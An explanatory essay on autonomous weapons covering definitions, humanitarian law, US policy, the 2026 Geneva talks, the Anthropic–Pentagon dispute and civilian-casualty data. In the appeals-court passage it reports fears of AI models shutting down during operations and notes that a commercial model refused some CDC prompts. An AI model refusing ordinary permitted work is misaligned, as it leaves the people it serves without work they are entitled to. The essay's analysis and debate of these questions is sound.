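# Autonomous weapons and the failure-rate argument: whether the harm from military AI is bounded by the harm of ordinary war

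## What autonomous weapons are and which rules apply to them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote US policy on these weapons, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded simple versions since the early 1980s, such as guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. Newer software can run on board a small drone and recognise a particular kind of vehicle from a camera image. Heavy radio jamming in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to use it.

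Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, and much of the wider debate concerns mistakes. Some people argue that although the machines will sometimes hit the wrong targets, human soldiers do too, so the added harm is limited. Others think the larger dangers are the speed and scale of attacks, wars that become easier to start, or the loss of human judgement, and they doubt that better accuracy would remove them. Judging between these positions requires knowing which weapons are at issue and what the law already requires of the people who use them.

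### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons. As JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* reports, it covers any system that can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. To engage a target is to attack it. The original 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, referred to "a human operator" but expressed the same idea.

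A weapon is autonomous if, once it is running, it both selects and engages targets itself, though a person still decides to send it and switches it on. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area, which is autonomous even though a commander can turn it off. The entry also defines three terms that recur in the debate. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the machine does part of the work while a person supervises and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", the machine selects and engages alone. The entry treats the difference between "on" and "out of" as a matter of degree, which is one reason people who agree about a particular weapon can still disagree about what to call it.

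A remotely piloted drone, however advanced, falls outside the definition because its pilot watches a camera feed and decides on each attack. A fire-and-forget missile also falls outside it because somebody chose the target before launch, even though nobody controls the missile afterward. The Council on Foreign Relations applied the same reasoning to loitering munitions, drones that can circle until a good moment to strike, and excluded them if a person designated the target in advance.

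A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for humans, who order the attack. The targeting software used in Gaza and Iran is of this kind. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and the US military is adopting. Horowitz described it to Schneider as a dashboard for senior commanders. It combines open and classified information about the enemy's forces, and it may come to generate increasingly specific recommendations.

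CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain, from fusing sensor data to choosing what to strike and when, as a weapon system in its own right, rather than putting such software in a separate category. The proposal has some force, because an officer who approves every item on a machine's list adds little to the decision. But the distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. The remedy for a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank is a better classifier or a narrower mission, whereas an officer who trusts a list too much needs training, time to check the targets and a reason to reject them.

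Even specialists find the terms unclear. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its AI in "fully autonomous weapons". Horowitz did not object to the company's position, but he complained that nobody knew what the phrase meant.

### Three weapons already in service

The Phalanx is a large, fast-firing gun on warships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that aims and fires the gun by itself. This meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but it has caused comparatively little alarm. The targets are missiles, and the ship may have only moments to respond. A sailor could in principle supervise each shot, but *Warfare* notes that humans monitor and react far less well than the machine does. Horowitz called the software in many such systems "good old-fashioned AI", meaning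 fixed rules that give the same output for the same input.

A radar-seeking missile, by contrast, is fired by a pilot who believes that an enemy radar is operating in some area. After flying a certain distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz classes this as a semi-autonomous weapon because the pilot had a target in mind. He also pointed out that the seeker will respond to a radar even if it is on the roof of a school or hospital.

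The third weapon comes from Ukraine, where pilots fly small one-way attack drones using live video from the drone's camera. Russian jamming kept cutting the link. One solution was to trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, sometimes for kilometres, but a cable can break. Another was what Horowitz called last-mile autonomy, in which software on the drone completes the attack if jamming cuts the link in the final kilometre.

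Whether that makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on its code. If the software only keeps following the vehicle the pilot chose, the drone resembles a fire-and-forget missile. If it carries a library of permitted target types and picks a target from what the camera shows, it selects as well as engages, so it meets the definition. The two versions may look identical from outside, and a software update could turn one into the other, so compliance with any rule that depends on the definition will be hard to check.

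It is uncertain how far armies have adopted autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in some conflicts, but not yet widely. One growing use is defence against drones. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks aerial threats and automatically aims firearms at them.

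### The duties the law of war already imposes

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, still covers them. According to Horowitz, the requirement of human responsibility is the same for a bow and arrow, a guided missile and an autonomous weapon.

Distinction means attacking only military targets: enemy fighters, their equipment, and places that serve a military purpose. Aiming at civilians is unlawful, and so is firing without any attempt to tell civilians and fighters apart.

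An attack on a lawful target may still kill civilians nearby. The rule of proportionality forbids such an attack only if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects to gain, and there is no formula for deciding what is excessive.

Precaution requires attackers to check before an attack and keep checking during it. They must do what they feasibly can to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

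These duties correspond to two different quantities, which the debate often confuses. The error rate is the share of attacks that hit something that was not a lawful or intended target. Collateral damage is civilian harm that an attack on a lawful military target causes incidentally. A weapon that hit only enemy tanks would have an error rate of zero, but it could still cause a great deal of collateral damage if some of the tanks stood beside houses.

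Autonomy makes the rules of proportionality and precaution the hardest to follow. A classifier that recognises tanks helps with distinction, but it does not weigh the value of destroying a particular tank at a particular moment against the lives of civilians nearby. The commander has to make that judgement before launch, and may know only roughly where and when the weapon will strike. The judgement becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches. Calling off an attack is even harder, and it is impossible for the Ukrainian drone once jamming has cut its link. These problems hardly matter when a Phalanx fires at missiles over open sea, but they do matter when a weapon is used over a town.

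Criminal liability generally depends on what the accused knew or intended, and a machine has no guilty mind. *Warfare* describes the worry that this leaves an accountability gap, and the standard reply that a person decided to use the weapon and is a better candidate for punishment than the tool. This reply is convincing when the weapon behaves as its user expected, but weaker when it behaves in a way the user could not have foreseen.

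### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. In War on the Rocks, Horowitz called it the world's first policy on autonomous weapons and said that nearly everyone misread it. Advocacy groups suspected that the Pentagon had a hidden stock of killer robots, while many officials there believed that the directive prohibited such weapons.

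The directive does not prohibit any autonomous weapons. As Lawfare explained, it only sets out when a system with a certain degree of autonomy needs an additional formal review before the department can develop it. It also does not require a human in the loop. In Providence's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024), a former participant in many Pentagon panels complained that officials kept reassuring audiences with a human-in-the-loop policy that had never existed. The directive's looser standard is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the setting, so the Phalanx can meet this standard.

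It is hard to tell how much the review has constrained anyone. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had needed to go through it. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need". The directive governs only how the department develops and fields weapons. Decisions to use force fall under separate guidance that military lawyers write, and under the treaty duties described above.

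The Pentagon updated the directive on 25 January 2023 but left its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to issue another update and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September. By early December there was no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version is the latest one known. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, had urged the department to update its definitions rather than replace them.

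Without waiting for the policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had set deadlines for firming it up.

### Geneva and Shenzhen, November 2026

That same autumn, countries considered international rules in Geneva at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting them.

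Early on Saturday 21 November, after a week of talks, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a group of government experts to report back in 2028. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico and NPR, reports that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The eventual rules could be binding or optional. Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

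In April 2026 the experts' chair circulated a text, quoted by JURIST, stating that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep these weapons within the law. Under its terms, which are not currently binding, states would use the weapons under a responsible chain of command, make sure that people can anticipate their effects, prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, keep the ability to deactivate it in time, and confine it to a defined area.

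Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China gave a more general account, calling for AI to be kept "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no written statement from the talks that included the agreement Bessent described.

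Bessent's wording also shifted. At one point he spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", and at another of no "major military operation" starting without a human. Under the second, narrower version, a general who orders an offensive satisfies the agreement even if a thousand drones then choose their own targets.

### Failure, or something else

The American rules focus on the risk of failure. The 2012 directive's stated aim, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, was to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. The causes it listed included human error, software faults, lost communications and enemy hacking. The belief that the main danger of autonomous weapons is how often they malfunction or attack wrongly can be called the failure-rate view, and it implies that better engineering is most of the answer. Horowitz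 comes close to this view on the weapons themselves. He finds the ethical case against a machine "not that persuasive" if it hits its target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old and a human remains accountable.

The failure-rate argument applies less easily to the radar on the school roof. A missile that strikes it has not malfunctioned, because its makers intended it to find radars. A more reliable seeker would only make the strike more certain. This leaves open whether the danger is that these weapons fail or something that remains when they work.

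## The argument that the harm is bounded, premise by premise

People who play down the danger of autonomous weapons may be making any of three claims. The first is the failure-rate view, that the weapons' mistakes are the main danger. The second is the bounded-harm argument, that military AI adds only limited harm because ordinary war already causes similar harm. The third, and most optimistic, is that the weapons will do more good than harm, mainly by sparing civilians and soldiers.

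None of these claims implies the others. Someone could believe that failure is the main danger and still expect some failures to be catastrophic, or accept that the harm has a limit and still think the weapons are not worth having. Yet people often offer evidence for one claim as if it supported another.

### Anthropic's objection and the Pentagon's reply

The AI company Anthropic made the best-known recent argument for the failure-rate view. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and the terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most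 of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable. An objection based on reliability no longer applies once the models are reliable enough.

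Amodei also wrote that without oversight, nobody could rely on these weapons to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". If judgement is a skill, this is another objection about reliability, and a better model could answer it. But troops also use judgement when they refuse an unlawful order, which a perfectly obedient weapon would never do. Amodei had that sort of danger in mind at least some of the time. Lin quoted a long essay Amodei published in January 2026, which called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and a government pursuing that would want its weapons to be reliable.

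The Pentagon's reply was mostly about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex". The department also said it had no intention of removing humans from targeting decisions (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). Michael later wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a court declaration, he said this demand came at a December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

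The immediate military stakes were small. In April 2026 the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not been asking for one. He also agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready for use in autonomous weapons.

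The dispute still went to court. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He then did so under two different laws. Lin struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear that case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had already moved about 90% of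 its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The appeals court's majority worried about the opposite kind of failure. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. That answers the fear of sabotage, but a model can also decline a task without anyone's intervention. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A more dependable model would remove much of Katsas's worry, and much of Amodei's fear that a model would attack the wrong people.

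### How bad one weapon can be

The idea that the harm is bounded came up more directly when Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, interviewed Horowitz in March 2026. Schneider suggested that the range of how bad things can get with autonomous weapons "seems relatively narrow". A weapon might blow up a school, or turn around and hit the base it came from. But he limited the point to single weapons, and immediately asked about a rogue drone swarm, a rogue brigade and a whole combatant command, the headquarters that runs American operations in a region.

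Horowitz was not very worried about the swarm, at least in American hands. Militaries are cautious about new weapons, he said, and an accountable human would still have to activate it. He worried more that senior leaders would show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Troops in the field have procedures, training and incentives that work against this bias, but these do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

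Dashboards that advise commanders are a large exception to the idea of a narrow range. A faulty drone can destroy only what its explosives can reach, but bad advice from a dashboard can misdirect every weapon under the commander's control.

Both men also thought that present-day weapons compared well with those of the past. Schneider guessed that a recent strike on a Hezbollah compound, which by his estimate killed 50 or 100 people, would have killed tens of thousands with the bombing methods of the Second World War. He may well be right, but nobody was proposing to use those methods. The proper baseline for an AI system is the civilian harm that would have occurred without it. In 2026 an advanced military's alternative is often a trained crew with a guided missile, which is much harder to improve on than a Second World War bomber.

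### The American case for benefits

The US government has come closest to the optimistic claim. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, American officials described five ways in which autonomy could reduce civilian harm:

- Mines and shells can destroy or disarm themselves when they no longer serve a purpose.
- Software can search hours of surveillance video and show commanders civilians whom they would otherwise have missed.
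- Computer models can estimate a strike's effects in minutes rather than hours or days, so planners can compare weapons and angles of attack.
- Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate, which allows smaller warheads.
- Robots can go ahead of a patrol or shoot down incoming rockets, so soldiers have less need to return fire in haste.

Their most striking example was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against it over seven years before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The officials also cited a missile under development, designed to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a metre of its target.

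These gains are real, but they are mostly in hitting a target that somebody has already chosen. The pilots at Thanh Hoa knew which bridge they wanted. An autonomous weapon also has to choose the target, and better aim does not help with that. The video search and the effects modelling are decision-support systems, so their benefits would survive a ban on autonomous weapons. The paper contains no casualty figures, and it describes what the technology could do without predicting that it would save lives overall. It still concludes firmly that states should encourage such innovation and not try to "stigmatize or ban" it.

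Other defenders of the weapons go further, pointing out that machines do not kill out of anger or exhaustion, and that the soldiers they replace cannot die in the fighting. The second point is strong, and it is missing from an argument that counts only civilian deaths.

### The five premises

Nobody quoted so far sets out the bounded-harm argument in full. A complete version needs five premises:

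1. The harm that matters consists of wrongful attacks and collateral damage.
2. Human fighters already cause a great deal of both.
3. Armies will not field weapons that do worse than their soldiers.
4. A weapon that fails can do only as much damage as its munitions allow.
5. The amount of war stays about the same.

If all five premises are true, machines will take over attacks that people would have carried out anyway, they will make no more mistakes than people did, and each mistake will do limited damage. Civilian harm should then stay near its present level or fall.

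The argument does not require perfect machines. Schneider compared the weapons to Waymo's driverless taxis, and the American officials of 2018 also mentioned driverless cars. A robot taxi that sometimes crashes is still an improvement if human drivers crash more often. By the same reasoning, we can learn little from footage of a drone hitting the wrong house until we know how often human crews do the same. However, an enemy has every reason to fool a weapon, while other road users rarely try to make a taxi crash, so the error rate an army measures on a test range may understate the rate in battle.

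Premise 2 is hard to dispute, although the toll varies greatly from war to war. Premise 4 is true of a single drone or missile if the only harm counted is the deaths its explosives cause. The argument depends on premises 1 and 5 more than their plain wording suggests, as a little algebra shows.

### What the argument holds fixed

The expected number of civilian deaths in a campaign is

H = N × [q·h + (1−q)·c]

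Here N is the number of attacks and q is the error rate. The average wrongful attack kills h civilians, and the average correct attack kills c civilians as collateral damage. The first term in the brackets covers wrongful attacks, and the second covers correct ones.

Premise 1 is the decision to judge the weapons by H alone. Premise 5 keeps N the same, and premise 4 keeps h from growing. The argument also takes c as given, because it imagines the same munitions striking the same kinds of targets. Only q is left to change, and premise 3 says that q will not rise. If machines have an error rate of q₁ and the soldiers they replace have an error rate of q₀, the change in civilian deaths is

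N × (q₁ − q₀) × (h − c)

As long as wrongful attacks kill more civilians than correct ones, a lower error rate means fewer deaths. The harm is bounded in the sense that deaths could not exceed N × h, even if premise 3 were false and every attack went wrong.

The argument depends heavily on what stays fixed, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a wrongful attack kills four civilians on average, and correct attacks kill an average of one civilian for every two attacks.

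| Case | Attacks | Error rate | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 1,000 | 10% | 850 |
| Machines with half the error rate | 1,000 | 5% | 675 |
| Machines that never err | 1,000 | 0% | 500 |
| Half the error rate, twice the attacks | 2,000 | 5% | 1,350 |

Halving the error rate prevents 175 deaths, about a fifth of the total. An army that responded by attacking 26% more often would cancel this gain. The machines that never err still kill 500 civilians, all as collateral damage.

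Better target selection could even raise the civilian death toll. Suppose an army attacks enemy commanders in their homes, and a correct strike kills five civilian relatives while a mistaken one kills one farmer. Each error the machine avoids then adds four civilian deaths if the army strikes a real commander instead. The law of war may forbid such strikes as disproportionate, but a lower error rate would not prevent them.

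The 2018 American paper gives some reason to expect the other quantities to fall as well. Smaller warheads reduce both h and c, and after the invention of laser guidance, destroying a bridge no longer took hundreds of sorties. Whether N falls depends on whether the army keeps the bombs it saves or uses them on targets that were previously not worth attacking.

The simplest way for the argument to fail is for N to rise, but it could also fail if errors cluster. If 1,000 weapons err independently 5% of the time, about 50 attacks will go wrong, and a campaign with more than 75 wrongful attacks will be very rare. Now suppose the weapons share a software fault that has a 5% chance of making all of them err together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The average is still 50, but in one campaign out of twenty every attack goes wrong, causing 4,000 deaths at four per attack. Premise 4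 limits the damage from each weapon without limiting how many fail at once.

A government might also start a war only because machines can fight it. The comparison with human crews doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the crews would have fought anyway. The right baseline for such a war is peace, so all of H is added harm, even if the machines make fewer errors than human crews would.

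The last possibility is that someone intends the killing. If a regime sends drones to kill protesters and the drones kill them, nothing has malfunctioned, so q can be zero even when all the dead are civilians. Premise 3 doesn't limit the harm here, because such a regime would be willing to field the weapon.

### Do an army's incentives protect civilians?

Premise 3 has to hold even in the most ordinary case, where the war would have happened anyway and the army is trying to obey the law. Horowitz defends it by saying that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". Commanders' and operators' lives may depend on their equipment, so they have strong reasons to reject anything unreliable. In 2018 the United States made the related argument that indiscriminate force wastes resources. It added that American commanders in Iraq had tried to spare infrastructure in areas that terrorist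 groups controlled, because this would make rebuilding easier. It concluded that military effectiveness and the protection of civilians were converging.

Another version of the argument starts from friendly fire. No army will buy a machine that cannot tell its own soldiers' uniforms from the enemy's. A machine that can do that should also be able to tell the enemy's uniforms from civilian clothes. So any weapon safe enough for the army would also be safe enough for civilians.

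But an army can protect its own troops without recognising anybody, because it usually knows roughly where they are and can release the weapon on the far side of the front line. One gun mount that the American officials described has programmable no-fire zones, and an army could draw such a zone around its own positions. It could also draw one around a hospital, but only if someone knew the hospital was there and programmed the zone. Families fleeing along a road do not report their location to the army. Many fighters also wear no uniform, and the same officials acknowledged that commanders sometimes mistake civilians for combatants in good faith, particularly when armed groups hide among the population.

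Some mistakes also matter more to an army than others. If the weapon hits a friendly patrol, the army loses its own soldiers. If it fails to attack a real enemy, that enemy may kill someone later. If it hits a civilian, the army loses a munition, and how much more the mistake matters to the army depends on the weight its commanders give to the law, public opinion and the person killed.

How sure the weapon should be before it attacks depends on how the army values the possible outcomes. Let B be the value to the army of destroying a real target and C the loss it counts if the weapon hits a civilian instead. If p is the probability that the target is real, attacking is worthwhile to the army when p·B > (1−p)·C, or p > C/(B+C). Suppose B is 10 and the army counts only the price of a cheap drone, so that C is 1. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real target exceeds about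 9%. If the army cares enough about civilians to set C at 90, the weapon should hold its fire until it is 90% sure. Even with the same classifier, the threshold depends on the army's concern for civilians, which premise 3 was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cheap weapons make this worse. An army that pays a great deal for each missile will insist on a good classifier because it will not want to waste a missile on a tractor. It loses far less money when it wastes a small attack drone. The drone also has to find something to hit before its battery runs out, or the army loses it for nothing.

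The American officials had a good reply about self-defence. Soldiers under fire have little time to check what they are shooting at, but robots, the officials argued, could let them exercise "tactical patience". An army can let a ground robot be shot at while someone works out where the shots are coming from. This could save many civilians during patrols and at checkpoints, where frightened people make fast decisions. But the army has to write this patience into the robot's rules, and an army short of robots may prefer to shoot first.

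Even an army that values civilian lives will not judge a weapon by civilian lives alone. Horowitz's standard for readiness is that a system should be at least as good as existing weapons, and for an army, "good" includes protecting its own soldiers. A weapon that kills somewhat more civilians than an infantry platoon would, but puts no platoon at risk, could easily meet that standard, whereas premise 3 holds only if armies would reject such a weapon.

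The argument also requires the army to know the weapon's error rate. Horowitz said that it is hard to work out how to test large language models for uses where lives depend on them, so an army could field a weapon worse than its soldiers without realising it. Outsiders have limited power to intervene. According to Constantin, Trump's June 2026 memorandum requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This is understandable, since no army wants a supplier to switch off its software during a battle, but it leaves the judgement about reliability almost entirely to the military and its own reviewers.

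Schneider asked a more basic question: how much could anyone rely on the legal safeguards when, as he put it, the secretary of war was telling commanders to kill everybody when they saw a boat? Horowitz answered that this would be a problem with the Pentagon's compliance with the law, not an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. His answer is fair but limited, because premise 3 is a claim about every army that will own these weapons, including those whose leaders do not mind killing civilians. Horowitz also allowed that some militaries might be more worrying than the American one.

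The incentives are therefore most reassuring for an expensive missile that targets tanks in open country, and least reassuring for a cheap drone that targets people in a town. Even where premise 3 holds, it implies only that a weapon will do no worse than the soldiers it replaces, which is less reassuring the more civilians those soldiers kill.

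## How many civilians die when humans do the targeting

The bounded-harm argument compares the machines' error rate with the soldiers', so it needs an estimate of how often soldiers get it wrong.

The figure people usually cite is the civilian share of war deaths. William Eckhardt's 1989 survey of wars across several centuries put it at about half. The shares in recent wars are scattered widely around that, even counting only the deaths that the fighting caused directly:

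| War | Approximate civilian share of deaths |
|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 0.3% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8–17% |
| Donbas, before the 2022 invasion | 25% |
| War against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | 28% |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | 40% |
| Russia and Georgia, 2008 | 53% |
| Lebanon, 1982 | 50–80% |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | about 75% |

Care in targeting explains little of this range. Only three civilians died in the Falklands because few people lived there and much of the fighting was at sea. In Kosovo, the high civilian share mostly reflects deliberate killing.

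Even in a war without massacres, the civilian share of deaths depends heavily on how many fighters die. The human crews in the earlier invented example made 1,000 attacks, 10% of them wrongful, and killed 850 civilians. If each of their 900 correct attacks killed one enemy fighter, civilians would make up 49% of the dead. If each killed nine, the error rate would be the same, but civilians would make up less than 10% of the dead.

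Newer counts have the same limitation. American and Israeli air strikes killed at least 2,362 civilians in Iran between 28 February and 7 April 2026, according to official figures in Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). This figure measures H, total civilian deaths, which could result from many errors or from few errors and a great deal of collateral damage.

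### Why American attacks killed civilians

Studies of individual attacks are more useful. Larry Lewis, a longtime analyst of American operations, found in a review for the research organisation CNA (2018) that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, meaning that troops attacked civilians they mistook for fighters. People often assume instead that civilians die because they are near a real target.

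In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw people digging on a ridge near their observation post, which the enemy had attacked every day for a week. One of the people seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one and wounded four.

In February 2010, a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours, so fear and haste explain less of the attack that followed. Image analysts noticed children and told the drone's crew, but nobody told the troops on the ground, who had to decide whether to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties.

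Lewis's figure of one half still isn't enough to work out an error rate, which also depends on how many civilians each kind of attack kills. In the formula for H, wrongful attacks cause half the deaths when q·h equals (1−q)·c. If a wrongful attack kills four civilians and a correct one kills 0.5 on average, the error rate is 11%. If a correct attack kills only 0.05, the error rate is about 1%.

The other major body of evidence comes from the air war against Islamic State. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, analysed 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. New York Times reporters visited the sites of 60 of these cases, and at 35 they located the point of impact and found survivors or witnesses.

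Misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases according to the Pentagon's files, but at the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The military's failure to detect civilians was a factor in a fifth of the cases in the files. It was a factor in 37% of the credible cases the Times visited and accounted for nearly three-quarters of the casualties in those cases.

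A single strike can involve both problems. A strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians. The military had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and had also missed children outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022).

The sites were not a random sample, so the Times' percentages may not hold for the whole air war. But the Pentagon's 4% is probably too low. An aircrew that mistakes a farmer for a fighter and kills him will usually record a dead fighter, and no one will discover the mistake without asking the neighbours. Military investigators had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. After a strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in 2016, the military reported 85 dead fighters and later accepted that 7 to 24 civilians might also have died. Khan found that the strike had killed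 more than 120 villagers.

The monitoring group Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths in total from the US-led coalition's actions, while the coalition has admitted to 1,437. Anyone comparing autonomous weapons with human targeting therefore has to choose between baselines that differ almost sixfold.

Many of these deaths would have happened even with a better classifier. In more than half of the cases the military accepted, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was fired. Overhead video does not show people inside buildings, and analysts sometimes looked for civilians for as little as 11 seconds. The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 reportedly began with outdated target data.

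Software has a better chance of reducing confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. In 2016 an American task force received a report of an explosives factory near Raqqa and then took white bags in a compound for ammonium nitrate. It struck the compound, which was probably a cotton gin. The strikes killed two civilians according to the military's review and nine according to online reports. Software without the original report might have classified the bags differently, provided that nobody had trained it on the same analysts' guesses.

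### Friendly fire

Soldiers sometimes shoot their own side, even though they have every reason not to. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%, according to CNA. At Nasiriyah, a controller told A-10 attack pilots that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. A company of Marines was there, and the aircraft killed at least ten of them.

These figures support the case for machines, since they show that humans make serious mistakes even when they care a great deal about avoiding them. They also undermine the claim that a weapon safe enough for an army's own troops would be safe enough for civilians. Lewis found that friendly fire was easier to solve than civilian casualties, partly because friendly units can share their positions and carry equipment that identifies them. Friendly fire became less of a concern fairly early in the wars,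 while civilian casualties remained a problem for years.

### Arkin's case for better-behaved robots

Only some of the civilian deaths that humans cause are honest mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that robots could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers in battle. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It does not have to feel anger or panic, and it could have better sensors and combine information faster than a soldier can. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their abuses.

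For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin relied on an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that the US Army Surgeon General's office conducted in Iraq in autumn 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily, and about 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

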